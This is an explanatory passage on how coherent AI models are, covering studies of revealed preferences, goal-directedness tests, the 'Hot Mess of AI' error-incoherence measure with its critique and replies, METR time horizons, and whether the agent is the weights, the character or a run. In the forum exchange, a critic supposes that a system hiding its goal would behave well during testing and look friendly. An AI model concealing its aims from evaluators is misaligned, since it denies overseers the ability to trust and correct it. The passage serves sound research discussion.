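*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) separates what models say they prefer from what they choose to do. It cites research that compared the two and found only moderate coherence.

Tests of goal-directedness give the model a goal, so they don't have to establish what it prefers. In Everitt and colleagues' experiments with blocks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. A model's scores were fairly consistent from task to task and differed from its raw performance, so they seem to measure something other than skill. Encouragement raised the scores only a little, unlike in the writing tasks.

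Effort is hard to separate from ability in tests of goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that an agent may keep failing because it can't do the task, not because it lacks a goal. The agent in that study did worse as the task became harder, but coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same. Xu and Rivera tried to recognise goal-directed behaviour without knowing the goal. In artificial worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the agent would ever stay in the same state. This clue is unlikely to help with a model that writes software.

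### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured mistakes instead of preferences. Suppose the right answer to a question is B. A model that answers C every time is making a systematic error, or bias. A model that answers A, C and D at random is making errors that vary. The researchers split a model's total error into these two parts and defined error-incoherence as the share that varies:

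$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means that all its errors are inconsistent. The score doesn't reflect how many errors there are, as two imaginary systems show:

| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Bias squared | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.015 |
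| Total error | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The strong system's error is a twentieth of the weak system's, and its answers vary much less. But its bias has dropped by a larger factor than its variance, so it counts as three times as incoherent.

The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, questions about a model's attitudes to AI safety, and repairs to real software. The researchers ran them on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

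The researchers' clearest finding was that errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so this might only mean that models guess more when a question is hard. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Yet when the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, errors usually became slightly more consistent. So longer reasoning may not cause the inconsistency. A model that can't find a solution may both reason for longer and give a different answer each time.

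As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors of all kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy general knowledge questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also ran a small artificial test. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function, which curves fifty times more sharply in some directions than in others. They trained models of various sizes to predict the program's next step, then had each model make the descent by itself. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point. Bias shrank faster than variance as size increased, so a growing share of the remaining error came from inconsistency. The researchers conclude that the models learnt where to go faster than they learnt to take a long series of steps reliably.

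Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent, because it reduces variance without changing bias. If we averaged ten answers from the weak system in the table, its variance would fall from 0.10 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.25 to about 0.03. The researchers confirmed the effect with up to 32 answers. But averaging rarely helps an agent that acts in the world, because the agent usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

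### Objections to the error measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the first version of the "Hot Mess" paper called this measure "incoherence", which readers would take to mean self-undermining behaviour. A rock is perfectly coherent by this measure, as is a broken program that gives the same answer to everything. A machine far more capable than people could count as very incoherent if its few remaining errors were random. The critique also argues that the paper emphasised its results selectively. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. In the bowl experiment, the small models' bias came from lack of ability, so it is little evidence about machines that pursue the wrong goal.

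In its theoretical argument, the paper points out that systems which pursue one fixed objective are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. The critic had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 reply to this. It objected that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and that rarity doesn't matter when developers deliberately train for useful, goal-directed behaviour.

A commenter added that good play can require randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat a predictable player, so the best strategy is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. A player who does this would look incoherent if we scored her by how much her moves vary, although any fixed choice would be worse. Exploration and creative writing also benefit from variety. These examples are a good reason not to apply the measure to every kind of behaviour, but they do little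 to undermine the results on exam questions, which have one right answer. In the software tasks, the researchers scored which tests the code passed, so different repairs that all worked didn't count as varying.

Someone else in the thread defended the measure. Many people who fear advanced AI expect a system to become good at achieving goals in general before it has learnt the right goal. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, so it should fail in the same way each time unless randomness happened to help. If capable systems mostly fail at random, that is some evidence against the fear. The critic answered that a system hiding its goal would behave well during the test, apart from a few random slips, and so would look both incoherent and friendly. The defender accepted that the evidence was extremely weak, but was glad to have any way of studying the question.

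One of the paper's researchers replied that the critic was partly right, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for very advanced AI. The researcher said a more precise name would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and presents the finding about long tasks as the most robust.

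The revised paper also gives a reason why errors might become more consistent in future. If developers train a system towards a badly chosen goal, better training won't remove the resulting error. If the makers of a news service wanted informed readers but trained it to maximise clicks, it would go wrong in the same way every day. As its other errors disappeared, this one would make up more of the total, and the service's error-incoherence would fall.

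### Longer tasks

Another commenter in the thread asked how anyone could think AI agents were becoming less coherent when companies were competing to have them finish longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even with the full reduction, GPT-5's figure would be nearly 50 times GPT-4's.

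The latest figures are much less precise. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Finishing long tasks requires good coordination over time. Suppose a single uncorrected mistake ruins a task. To succeed half the time, a model must get each step right 99.3 per cent of the time if the task has 100 steps, and 99.93 per cent if it has 1,000. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can be less reliable at each step, but repairing them also keeps later steps in line with earlier ones. The growth in the length of tasks that models can finish is therefore strong evidence that more capable models coordinate their work better, as Amodei expects.

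Growth in models' time horizons doesn't contradict the finding that errors vary more on long tasks. One model might succeed on half its attempts at every ten-hour task, while another always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the others. Both succeed on half of their attempts overall, so both have a time horizon of ten hours. But if we score success as 1 and failure as 0, the first has an error-incoherence of 0.5 and the second has 0. A model's horizon can therefore grow from minutes to hours while the tasks at its limit still go wrong in a different way each time.

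The length of the tasks a model can complete is also weak evidence about whether it has consistent preferences or a single purpose. The tester sets the goal of each task, and the model needs to pursue that goal only until the task ends. A model can write working software even if its preferences about unrelated things change from day to day.

### Weights, characters and runs

These tests also differ in whether they treat the agent as the model's weights, its default character or a single run. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The default character is the typical manner and apparent values that training gives the model. A run is one conversation or task, from the first instruction to the last action. At users' request, the same weights might produce a cautious accountant in one run and a reckless gambler in another.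 Both could pursue their own aims consistently even if the weights as a whole favoured no consistent aim.

Ajayi and colleagues note that some researchers regard a model as a mixture of billions of possible characters. If so, a test of the model's preferences measures those of whichever character answers. The role a model is given does seem to affect its answers. According to *Revealed Rationality*, a 2025 study by Wen found that asking a model to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its budget choices substantially less consistent.

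The preference studies combine answers from thousands of separate runs, so they test the weights and the default character. No run had access to the choices made in another. The woman torn between music and law avoids a loss by remembering which job she has already turned down, but a model that starts afresh with every question can't do this. Circular preferences across separate runs therefore don't show that a trader could exploit the model within one run, where its earlier trades would be in the context. A model whose separate answers agree might also still contradict itself late in a long task.

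Hägele and colleagues also compared separate runs. Their colleague in the thread said that consistency among the errors within one run is a different property, which they hadn't studied. METR instead scores whether individual runs succeed. A model could therefore become more coherent within each run without its runs becoming more alike.

Inconsistency between runs can still waste money if all the runs serve the same owner. Suppose a company uses one model to buy computing time for all its departments. In one run the model pays £40 for an hour, and in another it turns down an identical hour at £30. Even if each run is consistent about the price it will accept, the company has paid £10 more than it needed to.
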